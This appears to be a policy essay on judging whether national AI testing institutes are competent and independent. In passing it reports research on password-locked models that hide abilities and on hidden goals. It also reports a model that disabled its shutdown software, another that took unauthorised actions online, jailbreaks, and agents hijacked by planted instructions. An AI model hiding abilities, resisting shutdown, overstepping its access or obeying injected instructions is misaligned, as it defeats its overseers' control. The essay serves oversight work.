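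*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent exercise, which tested models that act through tools such as email or a command line. Singapore again ran the main tests in the part on fraud and data leaks. The two models behaved safely in 46% and 23% of tasks on average. Two automated graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had not been a problem language in the earlier exercise. The two exercises used different graders and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to accredit institutes for each test separately.

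Canada's testers, who handled Farsi, noticed that weak models can look safe. Both models often began a harmful task in Farsi but failed to finish it because they could not use the translated tools. A tester who looked only at the share of harmful tasks completed could have concluded that the models were safe in Farsi. The Canadian testers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

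In the hacking part, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models from a common baseline, and each then varied some of the settings. The choice of benchmark made by far the most difference. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect overall, and more randomness in the output hurt one of the two models. (The report's closing summary names the other model, apparently by mistake.)

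Faults in the tests may have mattered more than any setting except the benchmark. On one of the two benchmarks, a keyword search found signs of a technical fault in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which ruined four attempts out of ten. An institute that missed such faults would report that the model is worse at hacking than it is.

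Prompts moved the reading score by up to 9 points but had little effect on the hacking tests, so an organiser can't use the standard deviation from one kind of test for another. Agents may need the widest margins. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a single model to a system and then to several agents adds "a lot more sources of variance".

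Seah and colleagues present their results by model, benchmark and setting, so B can learn which choices matter but not which institute measured well. Some members have no measurements to judge. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed every member's documented role in the three exercises and found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of them. Their staff may be able to, but these exercises can't show it. The paper also found no later published exercise, so the most recent joint evidence dates from July 2025.

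### The July 2026 guidance

The Network's members completed their first joint guidance around the time of their meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which takes its initials from the Network's new name, is written for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. Evaluators should:

- write down what they want to measure and why, and check that the benchmark measures it;
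- adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another;
- run each task several times and report how uncertain the result is;
- check automated graders against human judgement on a sample of answers;
- keep full logs, with the model version, the provider and all the settings;
- read transcripts for cheating, technical faults and signs that the model has noticed it is being tested.

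Much of this would have helped in the joint exercises. Reading the failed transcripts would have revealed the wrong file name, and comparing the automated grader's results with those of human graders would have revealed the warnings that caused its grading errors.

Proficiency testing is harder if evaluators follow NAAIMES's rule of thumb, which is to use 70–80% of the tasks for adjusting their prompts and only 20–30% for the final measurement. With 100 tasks, that leaves about 25 for the measurement, and the sampling error at a 40% success rate rises to almost 10 points. The institute that reported 56% would then have a z-score of 1.6 and would pass. The organiser would need about 400 tasks to bring the error back down to 5 points. NAAIMES adds that the number of tasks matters more than the percentages.

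The guidance covers only automated tests that use existing benchmarks, mostly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person with a task. A's three-week attempt to get a model to coach a beginner through growing a pathogen would largely fall outside the guidance, as would the interpretation of the results.

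The members also list questions they haven't settled. They don't know how to measure a model's awareness of being tested when the model doesn't mention it. They haven't agreed whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, or which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritise. A new institute would probably need answers to the questions about money first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises one answer from a companion post by France's institute, which suggests beginning with light tests and first asking which results would change a decision. According to UK AISI, the Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

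For B, the biggest omission is that the guidance gives nobody the job of checking whether an evaluator has followed it. It also has no pass mark. If A's institute says it complies, B has only the institute's word for it. An accreditation body could turn the list into requirements that its assessors check on a visit, much as they already do with ISO/IEC 17025.

### Whose answer counts as correct

A z-score is only as reliable as its reference value. The organiser of a chemistry proficiency test can dissolve a known weight of lead in water, so the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's measurement. Nobody can set a correct answer in this way for how often Llama 3.1 answers reading questions correctly, because the rate depends on how the tester asks them.

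When organisers in other fields don't know the true value, they often use the consensus of expert laboratories or of all participants instead. In AI, the experts would presumably be the institutes that led the joint exercises, and a newcomer would score well by agreeing with them.

The pilot's reading results, which averaged 77.8, show how badly this scoring can go wrong. If the British margin of 0.4 points were used as the standard deviation, Singapore would pass with a z-score of −0.8. Britain, which got the least out of the model, would fail with a score of about −11, and the United States, which got the most, would fail with about 12.

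Agreement between institutes is still some evidence that their results are correct. Singapore found its fault in the maths test only because two other institutes had got different results. But B should ask how independent the institutes were, since those that share prompts, software and graders can make the same mistakes.

The institutes already share many methods. The July guidance builds most heavily on a draft from NIST, the American standards institute, which houses the US testing body, CAISI. In a February statement, NIST (2026) said that the Network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the Network. These methods may well be the best available, but if they also set the reference value, an institute that uses a better method will at first look incompetent.

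The guidance could add to this pressure. Under the guidance, evaluators should check before the final run that their results are broadly consistent with the developer's or other published scores, and investigate large gaps. This is a sensible precaution against faulty copies of a model, but a new institute may search hard for errors in a surprising result and hardly at all in an expected one. If the developer has underestimated its model, the institute may then repeat the underestimate.

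A tester who disagrees with the others is sometimes right. In the language exercise, one prompt was meant to tempt the model into violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's testers pointed out that the copyright had already expired in Canada, so a helpful answer would have been harmless there. Kenya could face a similar problem because the automated graders had trouble with Kiswahili. If an organiser used those graders to set the reference value, Kenya's native speakers would lose marks for correct judgements. The Network avoided this by giving human judgement precedence, although Vij and colleagues acknowledge that most languages had few reviewers.

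One alternative is to use tasks whose answers anyone can check. In many hacking tests, the model has to find a hidden string of text, and either does or doesn't. An organiser could set the reference value by counting every task that any participant got the model to solve without cheating. A newcomer that got the model to solve more tasks than the established institutes did would then raise the reference value, instead of being marked wrong for not matching it.

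Another option is to keep the test data secret. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that will run models on sealed datasets and score them all the same way, MeriTalk reported. The programme tests models rather than evaluators, but an organiser could compare an institute's result for a model with the programme's. Using sealed data would protect against leaked answers, but the comparison would make a US government body the judge of every other institute, which a Chinese institute is unlikely to accept.

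The closest equivalent to dissolving lead in water is to plant a property in a model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often recovered the ability. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data, so an organiser who wants to measure skill has to give every institute the same access.

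B could also use planted properties to estimate the false-pass rate, which has to be below about 24% in the hospital example. Suppose an organiser mixes 20 models that have a hidden ability with others that don't. An institute with a true false-pass rate of 24% would miss at most one of the 20 only about 3% of the time, and at most two about 11% of the time. B should therefore be more confident that the rate is below 24% after one miss than after two.

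The method has weaknesses. A planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one a model learns in ordinary training, and institutes may learn to recognise the traces of planting. The organiser should also avoid planting anything dangerous and might instead plant fluency in an invented code, but skill at finding that may not carry over to finding dangerous biological abilities.

B can plant the properties itself in copies of an open model and give them to A's institute to test. B then knows the right answers without having to trust anyone else's measurements. If the leading institutes planted the properties instead, they would know the answers, which could give them the same power over newcomers as a consensus would.

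## How to judge whether an institution is independent

If A's institute finds every ability that B has planted in a test model, it is clearly competent. But B still doesn't know whether the institute would publish a bad result about A's largest AI company. The institute might not publish it because of its government's foreign policy, because it has a duty to promote national industry, or because it relies on the companies whose models it tests.

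Foreign policy can bias an institute's findings in either direction. A government that wants other countries to avoid a rival's model gains from a finding that the model is weak, while one that wants tighter export controls gains from a finding that it is dangerously strong. B can check who appoints and dismisses the institute's head, who must approve its reports, and whether ministers add their own interpretation to the results.

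A duty to promote industry is usually the easiest pressure to spot, because governments write it into mission statements. For B, it is harder to tell whether the people who promote the products also supervise the people who test them.

Reliance on companies is harder to see. If no law requires a company to hand over its models, an institute that embarrasses the company may get its next model late or not at all. B can ask to read the institute's agreement with the company and check whether it lets the company edit or delay reports, or withdraw access. If the agreement is secret, B can at least count how often the institute has published something the company would have preferred to keep quiet.

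None of these facts shows that a particular result is wrong, but they do tell B which results to examine most closely.

### CAISI's mandate

The American institute has had three names since 2023. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Its main role stayed largely the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In late September 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

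The mandate matters more than the names, and it contains all three pressures. NIST's official page for the institute, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes it the industry's main contact point in government and directs it to reach voluntary agreements with developers. It must assess the systems of "adversaries", including any backdoors. It must also represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", and work with NIST staff to secure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

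CAISSI's testers may end up answering directly to the officials who make AI policy. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by The Information that the administration plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, whom Lutnick had already invited to help manage the institute. The report relies on unnamed officials, and the move may be partly meant to improve coordination, as one of them claimed.

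NIST, the parent agency, has also changed the aims of a consortium that advises it on AI measurement. More than 280 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, joined the original AI Safety Institute Consortium. MeriTalk reported that NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026 and widened its scope. NIST says the group will now help build "an AI evaluation ecosystem" and also promote "the use of U.S.-developed AI technology and systems". Its task groups will work on evaluation methods and early drafts of testing standards. Companies that sell AI will therefore help design the tests, in a group that officially aims to promote the use of American AI.

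NIST has long had the job of promoting American industry, and laboratories around the world still buy its reference materials because they can check a sample of steel or river mud with their own instruments. Its record is worse where outsiders could not easily check its work. In 2013, after press reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks, NIST advised people to stop using one of its own cryptographic standards, which the National Security Agency was suspected of weakening. Under its new mandate, CAISI is to work with the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods, so a foreign government has some reason to ask for evidence beyond CAISI's own assurances.

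CAISI also relies on industry for some of its tests. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, built a set of 600 chemistry questions in partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Expert reviewers checked the questions, and Meta's stake doesn't make them bad, but an outsider should want to know whether Meta's staff could see them.

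CAISI depends much more on American developers than on Chinese ones. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so CAISI doesn't need DeepSeek's cooperation and loses nothing by criticising it. But it needs the goodwill of OpenAI and Anthropic to test versions of their models that the public can't get. A harsh report on OpenAI would therefore be much stronger evidence of candour than a harsh report on DeepSeek.

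### What CAISI has found about Chinese models

CAISI has published at least six assessments of Chinese models, one of them with the UK's institute.

| Published | Chinese model | American comparators | Tests | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks | Behind on performance, cost and security |
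| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 8 capability benchmarks, censorship | Best Chinese model so far, but behind the American leaders |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 capability benchmarks, cost | About 8 months behind |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 9 capability benchmarks, hijacking, safeguards | Level with a US model from 6 months earlier |
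| 23 July 2026 (with the UK) | Kimi K3 | Leading US models at hacking | Exploit writing, simulated company network | Reached step 17 of 32 in the network attack, against 28.5 |
| August 2026 or later | GLM-5.3 | Leading US systems | Included exploit writing | About 4 months behind |

The first assessment was the most one-sided. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. When a common jailbreak was used, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they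 were working on.

Lutnick introduced these results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". His second claim goes well beyond the evidence, since CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company and no other foreign models. The measurements could still be right, so B should judge them by the tables and disregard Lutnick's remarks. But B should also consider whether CAISI could have published a result that embarrassed him.

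CAISI also counted how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The result is useful, but a foreign ministry worried about propaganda from either side would also need an equivalent test for claims the US government would like people to believe, which CAISI's evaluation lacks.

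An evaluator's main finding can depend on which model it chooses for comparison. CAISI reported scores on eight capability benchmarks for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model scored below GPT-5 on seven, but above gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, also on seven. CAISI led with the gap to the leading American models, and added that Kimi K2 Thinking improved on earlier open-weight models. A health ministry that wants to run a model on its own computers can't download GPT-5, so it needs the comparison with gpt-oss.

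### How many months behind?

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined nine benchmarks into one number with a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then:

1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scores models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI also expresses the gap in months by looking at when American models reached a similar level. DeepSeek's model performed much like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

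DeepSeek's technical report implies a lag of about two months. Both figures can come from honest measurements, because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. DeepSeek's model nearly matched the American ones on three mathematics benchmarks, where almost every model scored above 90%. It fell far behind on three tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported: abstract puzzles (46%, against 79% for GPT-5.5), CAISI's unpublished programming test (44% against 78%) and hacking challenges (32% against 71%, with DeepSeek's score estimated from a subset of the tasks).

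Either side could have picked tests that suited it. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which is the right defence, but it cites no dated public record that DeepSeek could check. Keeping tests secret does help, because developers can't train on them. CAISI also gives each of five subject areas equal weight, so the single puzzle benchmark counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined. Counting every benchmark equally would probably shrink the gap.

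CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company, with American models. CAISI switched off the American developers' safety filters when it measured what their models could do, and switched them back on when it measured how well the models refuse dangerous requests. Each choice is reasonable for its own purpose, but the report therefore shows the American models at their most capable in one half and at their safest in the other, a combination no customer can buy. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers throughout, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its online service, and warned that results from that service might differ.

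CAISI took care to be fair to GLM-5.2 in other ways. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and ran the mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai, without which scores were 5–10% lower. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up properly.

### Reading the direction of a result

B can't tell whether CAISI is independent by checking whether its results favor the United States, because American officials can use almost any result. A low score for a Chinese model helps American companies sell their own models, and a high score helps officials who want more restrictions on China.

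The estimate of how far China lags behind the US in AI is the clearest example of this. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. On that view, an estimate of eight months allows a longer slowdown than an estimate of four. When Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, they had no clear answer, and she found that they treat China as catching up whatever the benchmarks show.

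The most informative results are therefore those that help neither sellers of American AI nor China hawks. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which undercuts the 2025 headline about cost. It also found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, though that model did less well against attacks CAISI designed for it and answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. These mixed findings are the best evidence in CAISI's published work that its staff report what they measure.

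A request for fast assessments could undo some of this. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of a major model release. A Chinese journal translated the proposal and, in a version republished by Huxiu, described it as a product of adversarial thinking, meant to lobby the American state into holding China back. The journal has its own loyalties, but a 72-hour deadline would be a bad idea even for a neutral institute, as an episode in Japan shows.

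### Have others found the same?

Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Chinese Open AI "GLM-5.3" More Than Doubles Predecessor's Exploit-Writing Ability* (2026) reports that the model first averaged 0.61 out of 16, well below the older GLM-5.2. The testers read the logs and found that the model had never submitted its work for scoring on 32 of the tasks. They changed three settings that control how the model receives and reuses its own reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34.

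A set-up fault caused the score of 0.61. If an American institute had published it, Chinese readers would have had good reason to suspect bias, and nobody could have told from the score alone whether bias or a fault had caused it.

The corrected figure is close to the 8.70 that Z.ai reports for its own model. CAISI's figure is higher, at about 9.8, but CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, while Japan's institute made one. B can use these numbers to run a rough test for bias. If CAISI favoured American models, its scores should exceed Japan's by more for American models than for Chinese ones.

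| Model | CAISI | Japan's institute | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (China) | 21.4% | 21.0% | 0.4 |
| Opus 4.8 (United States) | 38.1% | 32.6% | 5.5 |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | about 61% | 52.1% | about 9 |

The American model falls between the two Chinese ones, so there is no consistent tilt toward either country. But this compares only three models, and the set-ups differ. CAISI tested Opus 4.8 with its outer filters off, and Japan's institute reran only the Chinese models after it changed the settings. Even CAISI's own figures vary, with GLM-5.2 scoring 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published six days later.

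UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found it about as good as Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, so UK AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months. For GLM-5.3, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* in The Straits Times reports that NIST estimated a lag of about four months. Private testers broadly agree that the model is strong. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, said that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own restricted Mythos model.

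This evidence makes it unlikely that CAISI invented its hacking results. However, Britain and Japan are American allies and fellow members of the Network, and Britain's testers publish jointly with CAISI. The closest thing to confirmation from China is Z.ai's own score, but a developer is not an independent evaluator. The 2025 security and censorship findings have been checked much less than the hacking scores.

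### The same questions for Britain and China

Britain's institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its head answers to a minister whose job includes attracting AI investment. When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic about using AI in public services. Agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed later that year. The OpenAI agreement covers both investment in Britain and sharing technical information with the institute, so a minister who wants the investment has a reason to avoid a dispute about the information.

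Foreign governments can read these agreements, but they can't read most arrangements between companies and testers. Britain has no wholly British company at the frontier (Google DeepMind is based in London but is American-owned), so its testers have less reason to favour a national champion. Their weak point is that they rely on American firms for access.

The institute does publish findings about those firms. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested at hacking and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That finding may not hurt OpenAI, because some customers will read it as an advertisement. A better sign of candour came in December 2025, when the institute said that its testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system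 they examined.

Chinese state-linked evaluators face stronger versions of the same pressures. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which tests models, belongs to the ministry that promotes the industry, much as NIST belongs to the Commerce Department. The Cyberspace Administration of China, also an office of the Communist Party, requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment that covers political content. It publishes lists of approved services, but foreign buyers can't tell from them which models failed or how narrowly the others passed.

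The Shanghai AI Laboratory is more open. In 2025 its researchers ran the same risk tests on Chinese and American models and published the comparison, which counts in its favour. They concluded that none of the models had crossed their "red lines". But the laboratory receives state support and builds models itself, so B should want to see its logs too, for the reasons that apply to CAISI.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group outside the state, has published awkward findings about a Chinese model. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) calls its report unusual. When Fangcun warned DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun says it took no money, computing power or special access from DeepSeek. Its core members come from Tsinghua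 University, so it isn't far removed from the state, but its report shows that people in China have been able to publish such a result at least once.

Political control alone is not a reason to trust Chinese state testing bodies less than American ones, because the party controls the former and the White House controls the latter. The stronger reason is that the press can scrutinize the American bodies more easily. American reporters found out about the plan to move CAISI's officials before the government announced it, and a similar story about the Cyberspace Administration would be much harder to report from inside China. It is therefore reasonable to assume a higher rate of false passes when Chinese state bodies test Chinese models, until those bodies publish enough for others to check their work.

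### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

In September 2026, after several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their offices, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets out what would make such evaluations credible. Some signatories have an interest in the conditions because they run testing organisations that could win the work, but that is a poor reason to reject them.

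Evaluators should be independent, meaning that AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and don't pay them according to what they find. A government institute easily passes the ownership test. The business test is harder to pass because governments buy AI. NIST notes that CAISI has an agreement to support evaluation for federal purchasing, so CAISI helps one part of the government choose products from companies that another part wants to promote. The letter also requires that evaluators have full editorial control. An institute could meet that requirement if its head could publish without a minister's consent, but neither CAISI's mandate nor the British institute's position inside a ministry guarantees this.

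Companies should also give several evaluators access and let them disagree in public. No institute can meet this standard alone, but a government can allow evaluators other than its own institute and publish its own testers' dissents.

The letter's transparency standard is that an evaluator should disclose its methods, the access it had, the terms of the evaluation and its findings, with only temporary redactions for reasons such as security or privacy. A state body can meet most of this standard, but secrecy laws may require an institute that works with intelligence agencies to withhold a result permanently, and B won't always know that the result exists.

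Governments do best on protection from retaliation. A company can threaten a small non-profit with a lawsuit or the loss of its funding, but it can't easily do either to a taxpayer-funded public body. But the letter was written for private evaluators and covers only retaliation by companies, not a minister dismissing the head of an institute for an inconvenient finding. A state evaluator would also need protection from ministers, such as a fixed term of office for its head that a minister can't cut short.

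The last condition is that the institution has the same access as a company's own senior risk staff. A law can require companies to grant this access, but CAISI and the British institute have to negotiate for it.

### Testing for bias

B can learn more from how an institute behaves than from its legal form, and it can test the behaviour in four ways.

One test of an institution's independence is whether it puts domestic and foreign models through the same protocol. This requires the same rules for choosing each model's settings: an equal number of attempts, equal effort to repair faults, and the same treatment of filters. The settings themselves can differ, since GLM-5.3 failed in Japan under settings that had worked tolerably for its predecessor. For GLM-5.2, CAISI could have reported every model's hacking score and refusal rate both with and without its developer's filters, including those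 on Z.ai's own service, so that readers could compare the models under the same conditions.

B can also ask for proof that the institute fixed its methods in advance. Before a model comes out, the institute would write down the benchmarks, the comparators, the weights and the formula for any lag in months, and publish a hash of the document. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, so the institute can keep a test secret and still show later that it didn't switch tests after seeing the scores. The rules need an exception for faults, or Japan's institute would have had to stand by 0.61. An institute that finds a fault should publish both numbers and explain the change, as Japan's did.

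Unfavourable results about domestic companies are the best evidence of candour, but B needs to know how many tests produced them. If an institute tests ten domestic models, three fail, and it publishes only the seven passes, its public record looks perfect. So it should publish a list of every model it has tested, even where it must withhold the findings. CAISI does not yet meet this standard. The model assessments in NIST's list of its work since the 2025 renaming are all of Chinese models, partly because the president's AI Action Plan directed it to publish such assessments. CAISI has disclosed flaws in an American product at least once, in September 2025, when it described how its testers had hijacked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in about half of their attempts. OpenAI had already fixed the problem by then.

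The strongest test of an institution's independence is for an institute from another bloc to repeat its work. A Chinese laboratory could download GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss, run ExploitBench on both, and publish its logs next to CAISI's, without either government sharing secrets or asking a company's permission. If the two institutes agreed on both models, each would have evidence about the other that no ally could supply. If they disagreed only on the American model, or only on the Chinese one, they could compare their logs to look for the cause. The laboratory could not check CAISI's findings on GPT-5.5 with its filters off, because only OpenAI can provide that version.

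## How money, computing power and access to models decide who can verify

An institute that never gets a dangerous model to test can't show that it would detect one. It can practise on open models and on models with abilities planted for testing, but the model that country B's hospitals want to buy runs on the developer's servers, and the developer decides who may examine it. An institute's record therefore depends partly on the officials who fund it, the companies that give it access and the government those companies answer to.

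A clean record is stronger evidence of an institute's reliability when the institute has tested more models. Suppose one tested model in three has the danger in question, and later events show which ones. An institute that has tested 30 models has then tested ten dangerous ones. If its true false-pass rate were 24%, about the highest that B can accept for its hospitals, it would catch all ten only about 6% of the time, so a clean record would be good evidence that the rate is lower. An institute that has tested three models has tested one dangerous one, which it would catch 76% of the time at the same rate. B can learn almost nothing from that institute's clean record, even if its staff are just as good.

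The UK's institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of its parent department, DSIT.

### What governments spend

Britain also publishes the clearest budget. Figures for the other institutes are older, cover more than testing, or are missing.

| Institute | Money | Staff | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66m in 2025–26, then £60m a year to 2029–30 | Over 100 technical staff | Access to the national AI Research Resource |
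| United States | Up to $10m from Congress for 2024 | – | – |
| EU (AI Office) | – | More than 125 in 2025, including staff who don't test | – |
| Singapore | S$50m, announced in 2022, for the research centre that became its institute | – | – |
| India | About $1.25bn for the whole national AI mission | – | – |
| Japan, Kenya, China | – | – | – |

A dash marks a missing figure, not zero spending. China's figure would be hard to produce because its association has no laboratory of its own, so someone would have to add up what each member spends on testing.

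The British figures come from DSIT's spending plans. They fall slightly after 2025–26 and then stay flat, so inflation will reduce their real value. The Indian figure comes from *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), a paper on who checks AI in the Global South. The paper also gives $10 million as the average budget of the Network's institutes, without citing a source. At that average, the eleven institutes in its count (the Network lists ten) would have $110 million in total. Britain alone accounts for roughly $80 million, which would leave the other ten with an average of about $3 million. Even if the $10 million average is correct, it is therefore a poor guide to what individual institutes have.

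Computing is probably not the main expense for a rich institute. Suppose a reliable hacking test needs 400 tasks, each run five times, at an assumed $10 a run. Testing one model would cost $20,000, and testing 30 models in four areas of danger at the same rate would cost $2.4 million. Britain's institute could pay for that with about 3% of its yearly budget, but an institute with $3 million a year would have little left for salaries.

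### What Washington can give and take away

CAISI, the American institute, has better access to models than any other institute. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had signed in 2024. All five major American developers now give it early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI will also study versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Officials from other parts of the government can take part in the testing, including in classified settings, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

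These agreements are voluntary, but the US government can stop a company from serving foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control directive of 12 June 2026 that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most capable models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then switched both models off for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

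The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to play the problem down, and the government has provided little evidence for judging between their positions.

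Access returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*). *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a group of American organisations had already regained Mythos 5 under a separate approval. To end the dispute, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A government that can close a company's foreign markets overnight can evidently get good terms from a nominally voluntary agreement, but neither Kenya nor Britain can make a comparable threat.

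As worded, the order should have affected foreign institutes, since most British government testers are foreign nationals and Anthropic mentions no exception for allies. Whether it did in practice is unclear, because Anthropic's statement mentions customers and users but not foreign testers. Four days before the order, the UK institute's red-team lead reported "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, meaning a method that would defeat the model's safeguards across the board, according to The Stack.

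Allied governments reacted badly to the order. Minval Politika's *Anthropic Denied Britain Access to a New AI Model*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the European Commission called security a shared problem and said measures should not discriminate against partners.

### Britain's access by invitation

The UK institute has no legal right to examine American models, but companies gave it extensive access for most of 2026. Before Fable 5's release, the institute, the US government and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. In August the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic said the testers had a version with its safeguards deliberately removed and had intentionally given it internet access, according to Dünya's *Anthropic Closed the Door on Britain*. The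 institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September.

This access greatly improved the institute's standing. It could report things that no outsider could have found, including some that were unwelcome to the company that had given it access. The Economist called Britain "the closest the world has to an AI safety inspector", in a headline cited by the Wikipedia article *AI Security Institute*. DSIT calls the institute the world's leading government capability in its field, though DSIT is assessing its own work. DSIT's claim that Inspect, the institute's free testing software, has become an international reference point is easier to check, because outsiders can see who uses it.

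On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations only, and left the UK institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for this, but nobody has confirmed it.

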